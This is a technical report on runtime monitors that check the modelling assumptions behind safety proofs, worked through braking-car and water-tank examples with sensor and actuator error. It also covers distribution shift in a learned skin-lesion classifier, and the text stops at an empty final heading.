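# Runtime monitors for modelling assumptions: soundness under sensor uncertainty, and what a satisfied monitor certifies about a learned system

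## Background: models, monitors and hidden quantities

A runtime monitor is a program that reads observations of a system while it operates and, at every check, either reports "satisfied" or raises an alarm. Engineers attach monitors to cars, aircraft and robots, often when someone has argued before deployment that the machine will behave well. A proof that a car will not hit anything depends on assumptions about the brakes, and an estimate that an image classifier errs five times in a hundred depends on assumptions about the images it will receive. If the road gets wet or a hospital replaces its cameras, the guarantee may no longer apply, even though the software has not changed. A monitor can check these assumptions during operation, and the question is what a "satisfied" report then establishes about the system.

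For some systems, a satisfied monitor implies that the system is safe. For others, it supports a much weaker statement, or one that also depends on several premises the monitor never examined. A monitor's *certificate* is the exact statement that follows when the monitor is satisfied, together with the premises that statement needs.

### Guarantees and verdicts

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate two things that the word "guarantee" tends to blur. An abstract guarantee is a statement about a model: a set of equations for the car, say, or a neural network together with the data that trained it. An operational guarantee is a statement about the real machine in its real surroundings. An assumption is a claim about how the model and the world correspond, and it carries the one guarantee over to the other:

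abstract guarantee + assumption ⇒ operational guarantee

If the assumption fails, the proof no longer supports the operational guarantee, but the car may still be safe, because a proof rarely covers every safe situation. An alarm about an assumption therefore means that the guarantee may no longer apply, not that an accident is coming.

The monitor's output at a check is its *verdict*. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The third is necessary because an observer sees only the beginning of a run, and often only some of what happens in it. Two verdicts are enough here, "satisfied" and an alarm that covers both "false" and "inconclusive", so a monitor must raise the alarm whenever it lacks sufficient evidence for "satisfied".

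### Why checking the property itself comes too late

A *property monitor* checks the safety property itself. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) call this design fundamentally flawed for physical systems, "because there is no way of reverting time". In their example, a self-driving car must always keep at least one foot from other cars, and the monitor measures the gap and raises an alarm once it drops below a foot. The design can be good enough for ordinary software, where the monitor suspends the program and the surrounding code handles the error.

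In an invented but realistic example, a car travels at v = 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at b = 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. The property monitor raises its alarm when the car is one foot (about 0.3 metres) from the obstacle, a distance the car covers in 0.015 seconds. When the alarm sounds, the collision has already been unavoidable for almost 40 metres.

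A useful alarm has to come while braking still helps. If the monitor checks every ε = 0.1 seconds, the car may travel another 2 metres before the next check, so the condition to test is

gap ≥ v²/(2b) + v·ε + 0.3 metres

which comes to 42.3 metres at this speed. The condition mentions only present quantities, yet whoever knows that it holds knows something about the future, namely that the car can still stop a foot short. That knowledge comes entirely from a model: the formula for stopping distance, the value of b, the premise that the obstacle stays put and that the car does not speed up between checks. (Mitsch and Platzer derive conditions of this kind from a safety proof, by a method called ModelPlex, instead of writing them by hand.)

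The model can also be wrong. On a wet road the same brakes might manage only 2.5 metres per second squared, which makes the stopping distance 80 metres. The monitor, still using the old value, reports "satisfied" at a gap of 50 metres. A car that begins to brake there hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. The monitor therefore must also compare the car's actual motion with the model. With the brakes fully on, the speed should fall by at least half a metre per second between two checks. If it falls by only a quarter, the model does not fit this road and its stopping distances are unreliable. An *assumption monitor* checks in this way whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold.

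Even in this simple case, a cruising car produces no evidence about how hard it can brake. The monitor can establish that the motion so far fits the model, but the certificate has to list the assumption that the next braking manoeuvre will fit it too.

When the monitor raises an alarm, a separately verified action called the *fallback* takes over; for the car, this is full braking. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe the general pattern as runtime assurance, in which designers pair machine-learning components, whose rare faults make them unfit for safety-critical work on their own, with safety monitors that they can verify. Under the framework in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that act physically, designers should give every monitored condition a required response and a deadline for it,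 because detection is useless once a safe intervention is no longer feasible. The fallback also depends on assumptions. If engineers verified full braking for dry roads, and the alarm went off because the road is wet, the fallback relies on the assumption that has just failed.

### Sound monitors and complete monitors

A monitor is *sound* if it reports "satisfied" only when the claim it certifies is true, so it never misses an alarm it should raise. It is *complete* if it reports "satisfied" whenever the assumptions hold, so it never raises a false alarm, such as one that triggers a car's emergency braking on a clear, dry road.

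A monitor can be sound and still useless. One that ignores its input and always raises the alarm is sound for every claim, because it never wrongly reports "satisfied". Similarly, a monitor that always reports "satisfied" is trivially complete. Real designs can drift towards always raising the alarm without anybody intending it. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) points out that if engineers verify a system only for noiseless sensors, a monitor of that assumption will reject almost every real system. A proof of soundness therefore means little unless we also know how often the monitor reports "satisfied" in normal operation.

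Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe, and most work on safety-critical systems tends to do the same. This seems right as long as the fallback is harmless and people keep responding to alarms, but neither is certain. Hard braking on a motorway can itself be dangerous, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University warns in its guidance on code-checking tools that too many false alarms soon lead users to ignore the results.

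That same guidance and *Augur* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting errors in database applications, call a tool "sound" if it gives no false alarms and "complete" if it misses no violation, roughly the reverse of the usage here. The confusion is old. In a talk at SPLASH (2016), a conference on programming and software, Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens observed that a sound dynamic analysis, which examines a program as it runs, is typically one that warns only of true bugs, whereas a sound static analysis, which examines the code without running it, is one that catches them all. He resolves this by calling an analysis sound when the claim made from its results is true, and then asking what that claim is. For a bug-finder, the claim is that its warnings are real, and for a verifier, that no other bugs exist. The monitors discussed here resemble verifiers, because the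 claim that matters is the one implied by "satisfied", and no claim is made from an alarm.

A stricter convention covers both verdicts. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) calls a monitor sound if it accepts only runs that have the property and rejects only runs that lack it. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) extends the definition to properties that involve time, and requires a verdict to be correct for every way the run might continue. The monitor that always raises an alarm is unsound by that standard if its alarms count as rejections, but in this report an alarm means only "not confirmed".

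### Doubt about the model, the sensors and the actuators

So far the car's monitor has used the true gap and the true speed, which no real monitor has. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the sensors, which supply the readings, and about the actuators (brakes, motors, rudders), which turn commands into physical effects.

Suppose the distance sensor may be off by up to one metre in either direction. This assumed maximum error is the *sensor bound*, Δ. If the sensor shows 43 metres and the condition requires at least 42.3, a monitor that treats the reading as exact reports "satisfied". But the true gap could be 42 metres, in which case the car, braking from the next check, stops touching the obstacle. The true gap is a *hidden state*, a quantity that matters for safety but that the monitor can measure only imprecisely or not at all. A sound monitor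 must account for every true value compatible with the reading, unless a proof about the controller has already done so. In this example, requiring a reading of at least 43.3 metres solves the problem. The problem is harder for systems that move and turn, which Mitsch and Platzer's theorems on imprecise sensors address.

Actuators add a discrepancy between a command and its effect. For example, if the wheels slip a little during braking, the car decelerates less than the controller commanded. The monitor can only infer the slip afterwards from the change in speed.

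The three doubts are hard to handle because they reach the monitor through the same readings. If the speed falls by less than expected, the road may be wet, the brakes may have slipped, or the speed sensor may have been slightly off. If the sensor's error is at most 0.2 metres per second, the measured drop between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.4. On a dry road, where the true drop in a tenth of a second is 0.5, the measured drop can be as small as 0.1. On a wet road, the true drop is 0.25 and the measured drop lies anywhere between −0.15 and 0.65, so a single pair of readings may not distinguish the two roads. Over a full second, the expected drop is 5 metres per second on the dry road and 2.5 on the wet one, while the possible error is still 0.4, so the monitor can tell them apart. By then the car has travelled nearly 19 metres. Imprecise sensors therefore delay detection as well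 as reducing accuracy, and the property monitor had already run out of time.

### When the model is learned

For the car, somebody could write down what the guarantee assumed: a braking rate, a sensor bound, an obstacle that stays where it is. A *learned model* is a function whose internal numbers a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples, and its assumptions look different. Take a classifier that receives a photograph of a skin lesion and answers "melanoma" or "benign". Its examples are photographs with confirmed diagnoses from one hospital. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which those examples came, that is, how often each kind of photograph turns up there and with which diagnosis. Developers usually assume *independent draws* as well: every example comes from this same distribution, and none influences which one comes next. (Ten photographs of one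 patient's back are not ten independent draws.)

Under these assumptions, accuracy is easy to estimate. The developers set some examples aside, count the classifier's mistakes on them, and expect about the same rate of mistakes on future patients, provided those patients are drawn from the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often make this "closed-world assumption" about the data a system receives in operation. Li and colleagues list it as "no distribution shift", an assumption in the sense defined above. The classifier depends on it as the car depends on the assumed braking rate. One hard braking manoeuvre can refute a braking rate, but a single photograph will seldom contradict an assumption about a distribution, because a distribution describes frequencies.

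Now a second hospital adopts the classifier. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a review of skin-lesion imaging, lists the ways in which image collections differ: institution, camera, how common the disease is, how readily doctors refer patients, and how they confirm the diagnosis. Some of these differences change which photographs the classifier receives. Suppose it errs on 5% of sharp photographs and 30% of blurred ones. At the first hospital, one photograph in ten was blurred, so the error rate was 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. The second hospital has an older camera and half its photographs are blurred, so the same classifier has an error rate of 17.5%. A change in which inputs occur, while the correct answer to each input stays the same, is called *covariate shift*.

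In *concept shift*, the correct answers for the same inputs change. This can happen in dermatology because the line between an atypical mole and melanoma in situ (the earliest stage of the cancer) is partly a convention. According to *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ*, a review of the problem, the thresholds have moved over the years towards calling borderline lesions melanoma, and specialists tend to give the same lesions a more serious diagnosis than general pathologists do. Suppose the second hospital receives the same mix of photographs as the first, but its pathologists diagnose melanoma in situ in four lesions out of every hundred that the first hospital would have called moles. A classifier that reproduced the first hospital's diagnoses perfectly would be wrong on those four. A monitor that reads only the photographs could not detect the change, because the photographs are the same.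 The correct diagnosis is a hidden state, like the car's true gap, but it has no Δ.

Actual moves between hospitals rarely involve only one kind of shift. If melanoma is simply more common at the second hospital, the mix of photographs changes, which looks like covariate shift. But it is purely covariate shift only if a photograph is enough to settle the diagnosis. An ambiguous photograph is more likely to show a melanoma at the hospital with more melanomas, so the correct answer for the same photograph changes too. Some photographs may also be of a kind absent from the training data, such as lesions under a fingernail. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the training distribution leaves the correct answers for such inputs undefined. The training data therefore can't be used to determine whether those answers have changed, because it provides no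 earlier answers for comparison.

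## How a monitor is derived from a safety proof

The car's stopping condition took a few lines of arithmetic, but the condition for a train or a turning aircraft is much easier to get wrong. If one clause is missing, the monitor will sometimes report "satisfied" when it should not. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016, extending a 2014 conference paper) uses a theorem prover to derive the condition from the model, so the derivation also proves the condition correct. This section assumes that the monitor reads the true values at every check. Sensor error and disturbed actuators come next. The example is a water tank that must not overflow.

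### The tank as a hybrid program

A *hybrid program* describes a system in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and physics runs continuously in between. The tank has a level x and a maximum level m. At least every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and sets the net flow f, which is positive when the tank fills. One round of the program looks like this:

```
f := ∗;                                  (pick a flow)
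?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε);                   (check its range)
t := 0;                                  (restart the clock)
{ t' = 1, x' = f  &  t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }     (let the water move)
```

The assignment f := ∗ gives f an arbitrary value, and the test after the question mark discards every run in which that value is out of range. The lower limit is −1 because the outlet can drain at most one unit per second. The upper limit is the inflow that would fill the remaining space, m − x, in exactly ε seconds. The part in braces is the *plant*, the physical side of the system, where the level changes at rate f while a clock t runs. The conditions after the & must hold the whole time, so the level never goes below zero and the controller runs again after at most ε seconds.

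The program does not specify how the controller picks a flow within the allowed range, so a proof about the program covers every strategy that stays in that range, whether it fills the tank quickly or slowly. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, takes the same approach for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware's acceleration controller filters its past values in a way that is awkward to express in logic, so Ishii's model allows any acceleration within stated limits. The monitor then checks whether the real controller stays within those limits.

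### All runs and some run

Write α for one round of the program and α∗ for any number of rounds. *Differential dynamic logic* (dL), the logic behind ModelPlex, has two ways of talking about what a program does:

- [α]φ means that φ is true after *every* run of α.
- ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after *at least one* run of α.

Safety needs the first form. For the tank, the statement to prove is

```
0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0  →  [α∗] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)
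```

If the safety formula used ⟨α∗⟩ instead of [α∗], proving it would not show that the controller is safe, because even an unsafe controller has *some* run in which the tank does not overflow, such as one where it chooses a flow of zero.

A monitor has a different question to settle. It has two successive readings, and it must determine whether the model could have moved from one to the other. Write x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the values at the later reading. The condition is then

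```
⟨α∗⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

that is, some run of the model ends exactly where the real tank ended. Here the box would be useless. The model allows many flows, so its runs end in many different states, and no observation could match all of them.

### The invariant

A proof about α∗ works by induction, since no one can check infinitely many rounds one by one. It uses an *inductive invariant* J, a condition that follows from the initial condition A, holds after a round whenever it held before (J → [α]J), and implies the safety condition S. For the tank, 0 ≤ x ≤ m serves as both J and S.

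A short calculation shows that a round preserves J. Suppose the level starts at x, between 0 and m, and the plant runs for t ≤ ε seconds. If f is negative or zero, the level does not rise. If f is positive, the new level is x + f·t, which is at most x + ((m − x)/ε)·ε = m. The plant's own condition keeps the level from falling below zero.

Checking that J holds now does not show whether the real tank is still behaving like the model, because J is only a condition that the model preserves. For example, let m = 10 and ε = 2, let the level be 9, and let a faulty controller set the flow to 1. J holds, but two seconds later the level is 11, which exceeds m.

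### From the formula to arithmetic

The formula with ⟨α∗⟩ would be a perfect monitor if a computer could evaluate it quickly. It contains a loop, an arbitrary choice and a differential equation, so it needs to become plain arithmetic first. The theorem prover, KeYmaera X, works through the program piece by piece:

1. One round is a special case of any number of rounds, so ⟨α⟩φ implies ⟨α∗⟩φ, and the prover drops the loop.
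2. The arbitrary assignment becomes "there is an f such that", and the test becomes an ordinary condition on that f.
3. The solution of the differential equation replaces the equation. After T seconds the level is x + f·T, and there must be some T for which x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε held all the way.
4. The readings settle the unknowns: f has to be f⁺ and T has to be t⁺.
5. Since the modelled level moves in a straight line, "held all the way" reduces to a check at both ends.

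What remains is

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
x ≥ 0  and  x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0
```

The proof attempt is bound to fail because many pairs of readings do not fit the model. The conditions left unproved when the prover stops become the monitor. At runtime, the monitor tests these conditions on actual numbers, and if they hold, the proof is complete for that one step. The arithmetic conditions may be stricter than the original formula. For example, if a reading goes missing and two rounds pass between checks, α∗ allows the two-round step, but the one-round monitor may reject it. This makes the monitor less complete, but it remains sound.

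Someone could have written these four lines by hand, but it is easy to make small mistakes. For example, the program contains t := 0, which suggests the check t⁺ = 0, but that check is wrong because the clock keeps running after the reset. Platzer's course slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, give another example, a bouncing ball. While the ball is in the air, its height x and velocity v satisfy 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This equation is not a sufficient check on its own, because it also holds if a ball falling at 3 metres per second is next seen rising at 3 metres per second from the same height, without having touched anything. Platzer's monitor excludes this case with the extra clause v⁺ ≤ v.

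The slow computation is done before deployment. Deciding whether a formula of real arithmetic is always true can take time doubly exponential in its size, whereas evaluating it on given numbers takes time proportional to its length. Monitor formulas can still be long. Mitsch and Platzer count 32 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the monitor that an earlier version of their tool produced for the tank. The same version produced monitors with 1,111 operators for a cruise control and 19,850 for a system that adapts a car's speed to the limit, partly because the simplification software could not handle formulas of that size.

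### One step that passes and one that fails

Take m = 10 and ε = 2 again, with the level at 9. The largest permitted flow is (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5. The controller sets 0.4, and the next reading comes two seconds later. Compare two possible readings:

| Condition | Level reads 9.8 | Level reads 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ 0.4 ≤ 0.5 | holds | holds |
| x⁺ = 9 + 0.4 · 2 = 9.8 | holds | fails |
| 0 ≤ 2 ≤ 2 | holds | holds |
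| 9 ≥ 0 and 9.8 ≥ 0 | holds | holds |
| Verdict | satisfied | alarm |

At 9.9 the tank has not overflowed, and both J and S are still true. But the extra 0.1 means water has been entering 0.05 per second faster than commanded. From 9.9, the model permits a flow of 0.05, which would fill the tank to the brim in two seconds. If the unexplained inflow continues, the level will reach 10.1 and the tank will overflow, even though the controller followed every rule.

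A reading of 9.7 also raises the alarm, which seems unnecessary, since a level lower than predicted cannot cause a flood. Mitsch and Platzer describe a looser derivation in an appendix to their 2018 paper, designed for motions whose equations have no solution in simple arithmetic, such as an aircraft's turn. It replaces the exact plant with any movement that stays inside a region the safety proof relied on. The tank's proof requires only that the level rise by no more than f·t. A monitor could therefore test x⁺ ≤ x + f⁺·t⁺ (with x⁺ ≥ 0) instead of the equation, and accept 9.7. It would raise fewer needless alarms and still be sound, because the same proof covers every such movement.

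### The chain, premise by premise

The argument from a satisfied monitor to a safe tank has four links:

1. J holds at the earlier reading.
2. The observed step is a possible step of the model. (The monitor establishes this.)
3. Every possible step of the model that starts with J ends with J. (The proof establishes this, before deployment.)
4. So J holds at the later reading, and because J implies S, the tank is safe there.

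The conclusion about each step is the first premise of the next, so the chain starts with the initial condition A, which someone has to check when switching the system on. Platzer considers this easy as long as A mentions only measurable quantities; if the check fails, the system stays off.

The theorem in *ModelPlex* has a further premise, not shown in the four links, that whatever the model leaves unchanged also stays unchanged in reality. Suppose m = 10 is the highest level the tank's wall can bear, and corrosion lowers that limit to 9.5. At a level of 9.8, the wall is overloaded, but the readings of x, f and t all fit the model and the monitor reports "satisfied". Mitsch and Platzer show how to add a check that such a constant has not changed, but the check needs a measurement, and few tanks have a sensor for wall strength. Quantities that matter neither to the model nor to safety, such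 as the water's temperature, may change freely.

Given these premises, the certificate establishes that J, and therefore S, held at every reading from the start through the latest one. It also guarantees that the tank will stay safe if its future behaviour fits the model. That fit remains an assumption, as it does for the car's next braking manoeuvre.

Ishii ran the Autoware monitor, written by hand following ModelPlex's approach, on recorded simulator drives. The simulated vehicles came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of their target points and within 0.8 metres per second of their target speeds. These results are useful evidence of how closely a practical driving system follows a verified model, and Ishii notes that earlier applications of ModelPlex to vehicles had used only simple simulators. But a check on recordings certifies only the recorded drives, and it comes too late to trigger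 a fallback.

### Checking commands before they act

The monitor so far is a *model monitor*. It compares two readings with a whole round of the model, controller and plant together, so it has to wait until the physics has happened. For the controller's part there is no need to wait. A *controller monitor* compares the command with the model's controller alone, before the command reaches the valves. To derive it, the prover uses a small trick: a differential equation may run for zero seconds, so the prover can skip the plant as long as the plant's conditions hold at the start. For the tank, this leaves little more than

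```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
```

When the level is 9, a command of 0.8 fails this test before the valve moves. Running that command for two seconds would have raised the level to 10.6.

The controller monitor does not depend on how the controller arrived at its command. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the condition for a car that must keep its position p above zero and whose controller sets a new velocity v⁺ for up to T seconds:

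```
p⁺ = p  ∧  p + T·v⁺ > 0  ∧  t⁺ = 0
```

Here t⁺ = 0 is correct because the physical dynamics have not run yet. The formula contains only values from before and after the controller's decision, so the controller can be a black box, such as a neural network.

If J holds and the command passes, the verified controller could have issued that command, and J will hold at the next reading *provided the plant behaves as modelled*. Platzer therefore limits the claim to "perfect environments".

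The usual arrangement of these parts is called *Simplex*. The monitor sits between an unverified controller and the actuators, and switches to the verified fallback after an alarm. According to Mitsch and Platzer, the original Simplex design switches when the controller misses a deadline or violates its specification, but assumes that the physical system matches its model. ModelPlex also checks that assumption.

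A simulation in *ModelPlex* runs both monitors on a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a control decision every two seconds. At second 4, the controller commanded too much inflow. The controller monitor rejected the command immediately, and the fallback drained the tank instead. From second 12 to second 14, the level rose 1/20 per second faster than commanded. The controller monitor could not detect this, because nothing was wrong with the command. The model monitor raised its alarm at second 14, when the level was 0.1 higher than it should have been. The fallback still prevented an overflow, but only because the disturbance was small.

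### Two recoverability theorems

In 2018, Mitsch and Platzer proved two theorems about an asymmetry that the simulation suggests. They define a fallback as any program whose commands would all pass the controller monitor. For the tank, draining at full rate qualifies while the tank holds water, and zero flow qualifies when it is empty.

**Theorem 1** states that if J holds and the fallback replaces a controller command that fails the monitor, then J holds in every state the modelled plant can reach under the fallback's command. This follows because the model's controller is allowed to choose the replacement, and every step of the model preserves J. The theorem assumes that the rejected command has had no lasting physical effect, which software can ensure by discarding the command before it moves a valve.

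**Theorem 2** concerns physical deviations. It applies when J holds, one step passes the model monitor and the next step fails it. If the fallback had acted *at the start of the failed step*, J would have held in every state that the *modelled* plant could reach from there.

In the tank example, the failed step began at a level of 9 and ended at 9.9. By Theorem 2, draining from 9 would have been safe in a tank that obeys x' = f. When the alarm is raised, however, the level is already 9.9 and the tank no longer obeys x' = f. The monitor can check a command before the system executes it, but it can detect a physical deviation only after the deviation has affected the system. The fallback therefore has to start from the resulting state, under the same altered physics.

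Suppose a supply pipe bursts and adds 3 units per second. With a commanded flow of 0.4, the level climbs from 9 to 10 in about 0.3 seconds and overflows. The model monitor raises its alarm 1.7 seconds later. An earlier alarm would not have helped much, because the level still rises by 2 units per second with the outlet draining at full rate.

So Theorem 2 alone does not make the real tank safe after a physical deviation. For that, someone has to assume a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Let δ be the largest difference between the real rate of change and the commanded flow. Mitsch and Platzer use such a bound in a third kind of monitor, the *prediction monitor*, which also runs before a command takes effect. It accepts a command only if J will survive every deviation up to δ until the next check. For the tank, this tightens the upper limit to

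```
f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ
```

With δ = 0.05 and the level at 9, the largest permitted flow drops from 0.5 to 0.45. The command of 0.4 passes, and the worst possible level after two seconds is 9 + 0.45 · 2 = 9.9. The model monitor raised its alarm at this same reading. Now J provably still holds there, and draining at full rate provably lowers the level by at least 0.95 per second. The fallback works from any safe level as long as δ is at most 1. Above that, the unexplained inflow can exceed what the outlet removes.

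The bound δ is itself a premise of the certificate. If the level is more than δ·t⁺ away from its predicted value, the real deviation must have exceeded δ at some time. Readings can therefore refute the bound, but they cannot confirm that it will hold for the next two seconds, when the fallback will depend on it.

### Between the readings

The monitor samples the tank level only at separate moments, so it can miss a violation between readings even when every reading fits the model. Suppose the level reads 9, the commanded flow is 0.4, and two seconds later the level reads 9.8. The model could have produced this pair of readings, so the model monitor is satisfied. But a surge may have lifted the level to 10.5, above the tank's limit, in the first second, and an unexplained outflow may have lowered it to 9.8 in the next.

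Better arithmetic would not fix this. Mitsch and Platzer relate the problem to the known result that evaluating a continuous system at separate points cannot in general determine which states it passes through unless its rates of change are bounded. They write that "unbounded deviation from the model between sample points just is unsafe", whatever the controller does.

The bound δ also limits what can happen between checks. If the level can rise by at most f + δ per second, then at any time t before the next check it is at most x + (f + δ)·t, and the theorem about the prediction monitor applies to every moment up to and including that check. A surge to 10.5 would require a rate of at least 1.5 in the first second, but the bound allows only 0.45. Between two readings, the real level can differ from the prediction by at most δ·ε, so more frequent checks reduce the possible error: it is at most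 0.1 with checks every two seconds and 0.01 with checks every fifth of a second. Without a bound on the rate, no checking frequency is high enough to rule out a dangerous surge between readings.

The timing of the checks is also an assumption. If the controller hangs for five seconds, the condition t⁺ ≤ ε fails, but the monitor can only report this at its next check, after the five seconds are over. Where engineers cannot justify any δ, the monitor still detects every departure from the model that shows up in a reading. Mitsch and Platzer call the fallback's role in that case "best-effort mitigation", with no guarantee of safety.

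## Soundness with imprecise sensors and disturbed actuators

So far the monitor has read the true level of the tank, and the valves have delivered exactly the flow that the controller set. A real monitor has only the sensor's reading and the commanded flow, but it needs the true level and the delivered flow to compare the tank with the model.

The central result of Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper is a set of three theorems about such monitors. In all three, the monitor checks whether *some* value of the missing quantity would explain its observations. The real value may differ, and the theorems' premises make that difference harmless.

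### Disturbed actuators

Suppose the delivered flow can differ from the commanded flow f by at most d. The model then needs a second variable, f̃, for the delivered flow:

```
f := ∗;  ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε − d);          (pick a flow, with room for the error)
f̃ := ∗;  ?(f − d ≤ f̃ ≤ f + d);              (the valve delivers something close to it)
t := 0;
{ t' = 1, x' = f̃  &  t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }         (let the water move)
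```

The controller's upper limit has the same formula as the prediction monitor's, with d in place of δ. Let d be 0.05, with m = 10, ε = 2 and a level of 9 as before.

The monitor still reads the level exactly, but it cannot read f̃. Its condition is therefore that there is an f̃ within d of the command for which x⁺ = x + f̃·t⁺. Solving for f̃ removes the unknown:

```
|x⁺ − x − f⁺·t⁺| ≤ d·t⁺
```

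For a command of 0.4 over two seconds, the monitor accepts any level from 9.7 to 9.9. The monitor for the exact model raised an alarm at 9.9, but this model allows a delivered flow of 0.45, which would produce that level. To reach 9.95, the valve would have to deliver 0.475, which is outside the bound, so the monitor raises an alarm. The safety proof for this model covers the valve's error, so error within the bound no longer counts as a departure from the model.

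By Theorem 3, J holds at the later reading if it holds at the earlier one, every step of the disturbed model preserves J, J does not mention f̃, and the monitor is satisfied. If the monitor is satisfied, the observations and some value of f̃ together describe a possible step of the model, and J holds at the end of that step. The real tank can differ from that end state only in the value of f̃, which J does not mention, so J holds in the real tank too.

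A tank with two valves shows why J must not mention the disturbed value. The controller sets an inflow of 1 and an outflow of 0.6, and the model allows each valve an error of 0.05. Both valves actually open 0.2 too far, so 1.2 flows in and 0.8 flows out. The level still rises by 0.4 per second, as commanded, and the monitor is satisfied because the readings are consistent with zero disturbance. J is true if it concerns only the level, but if it also limited the inlet flow to 1.1, that part would be false and the monitor would not detect the violation.

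A satisfied monitor therefore establishes only that the actuators' combined effect was one that the model allows, not that the actuators stayed within their bounds. That is often enough. *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021), a patent on the method, gives the example of a car, whose safety usually depends on the resulting speed, which it can measure, rather than on the acceleration that the wheels actually delivered.

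The model also holds f̃ constant between two control decisions. A valve that delivers too much in the first second and too little in the next can leave the same level as a steady one. As with the surge between readings, the level between decisions is safe only if the error stays within d throughout.

### An explanation that is safe and a level that is not

Imprecise sensors are harder to handle because J refers to the true level, which is hidden. Let y be the true level, ŷ the reading, and Δ = 0.2 the bound on the sensor's error. A reading of 9 then means the true level is between 8.8 and 9.2.

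By analogy with the valve, the monitor checks whether there is a level within Δ of the first reading from which the model reaches a level within Δ of the second. In the notation of differential dynamic logic, where α now ends by taking a fresh measurement, the condition is

```
∃y ∈ [ŷ − Δ, ŷ + Δ]  ⟨α⟩ (the model's readings and commands match the observed ones)
```

For the tank it reduces to

```
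|ŷ⁺ − ŷ − f·ε| ≤ 2Δ
```

because each of the two readings may be off by Δ. This is the *pairwise monitor*, since it compares each reading only with the one before.

To see what such a check is worth, start with a controller that treats the reading as exact. At a reading of 9 it may set the flow to 0.5. If the true level is 9.2, it reaches 10.2 two seconds later and the tank overflows, although the sensor and the valve both worked as specified. The obvious repair is to plan for the highest level compatible with the reading:

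```
f ≤ (m − ŷ − Δ)/ε = (10 − 9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4
```

This controller is safe in the ordinary sense. If the level obeys x' = f and the sensor error stays within its bound, the level never exceeds 10.

Now suppose the tank deviates from its model. The reading is 9, the true level is 9.2 and the controller sets 0.4, but a leaking supply pipe adds another 0.1 per second. After two seconds the level is 9.2 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 10.2, and the tank has overflowed. The sensor is 0.2 too low and shows 10.0. This differs from the expected 9.8 by 0.2, which is below 2Δ = 0.4, so the monitor reports "satisfied".

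These readings could mean that the level rose from 9.1 to 9.9, with the sensor 0.1 too low at first and 0.1 too high afterwards. The model allows every step of this explanation, and the final level is safe, but this is not what happened in the tank. The existence of a safe explanation is therefore not enough for soundness, even when the controller has a correct safety proof and the sensor stays within its bound.

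### Contraction-safety

The remedy is to prove a stronger property of the model before deployment. A model is *contraction-safe* if, whenever J is true for all values within Δ of the current reading, every step leaves J true for all values within Δ of the next reading. At the start of the step, the true value must also lie within Δ of the reading, a condition that Mitsch and Platzer's definition leaves implicit. An ordinary safety proof shows only that the true level still satisfies J after the step, whereas this proof shows that every level compatible with the reading does.

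For the tank, the calculation needs only the upper limit:

1. The reading is ŷ, so the level is at most ŷ + Δ.
2. After ε seconds, the modelled level is at most ŷ + Δ + f·ε.
3. The sensor may add another Δ, so the next reading is at most ŷ + 2Δ + f·ε.
4. The levels compatible with that reading extend up to ŷ + 3Δ + f·ε, and this must not exceed m.

The controller's limit is therefore

```
f ≤ (m − ŷ − 3Δ)/ε
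```

At a reading of 9, the largest permitted flow is (10 − 9 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2. An exact sensor would have allowed 0.5.

With a flow of 0.2, the pairwise monitor predicts a reading of 9.4 and accepts readings from 9.0 to 9.8. If the level had risen above 10 for any reason, a sensor that errs by at most 0.2 would show more than 9.8, and the monitor would raise an alarm.

**Theorem 4** makes this general. Suppose the model is contraction-safe, J holds for all values within Δ of the earlier reading, and the sensor errs by at most Δ at both readings. If the pairwise monitor is satisfied, J holds for the true value at the later reading. The proof has four steps:

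1. The monitor is satisfied, so there is a value within Δ of the earlier reading from which the model can produce the later one.
2. J holds for all values within Δ of the earlier reading, so the model's step starts from the condition that contraction-safety requires.
3. By contraction-safety, J holds for all values within Δ of the later reading.
4. The sensor errs by at most Δ, so the true value is one of them.

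The explaining value is not needed after step 3. It only shows that the model could have produced the later reading, and contraction-safety covers every true value consistent with such a reading. Step 3 also establishes the premise for the next check, so the argument can continue for as long as the monitor is satisfied.

None of the four steps assumes that the hidden level moved as modelled, so the certificate still holds for the leaking tank, which would break that assumption. The level is safe at each satisfied check, even if the explanation that the monitor found is false.

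### What the margin costs

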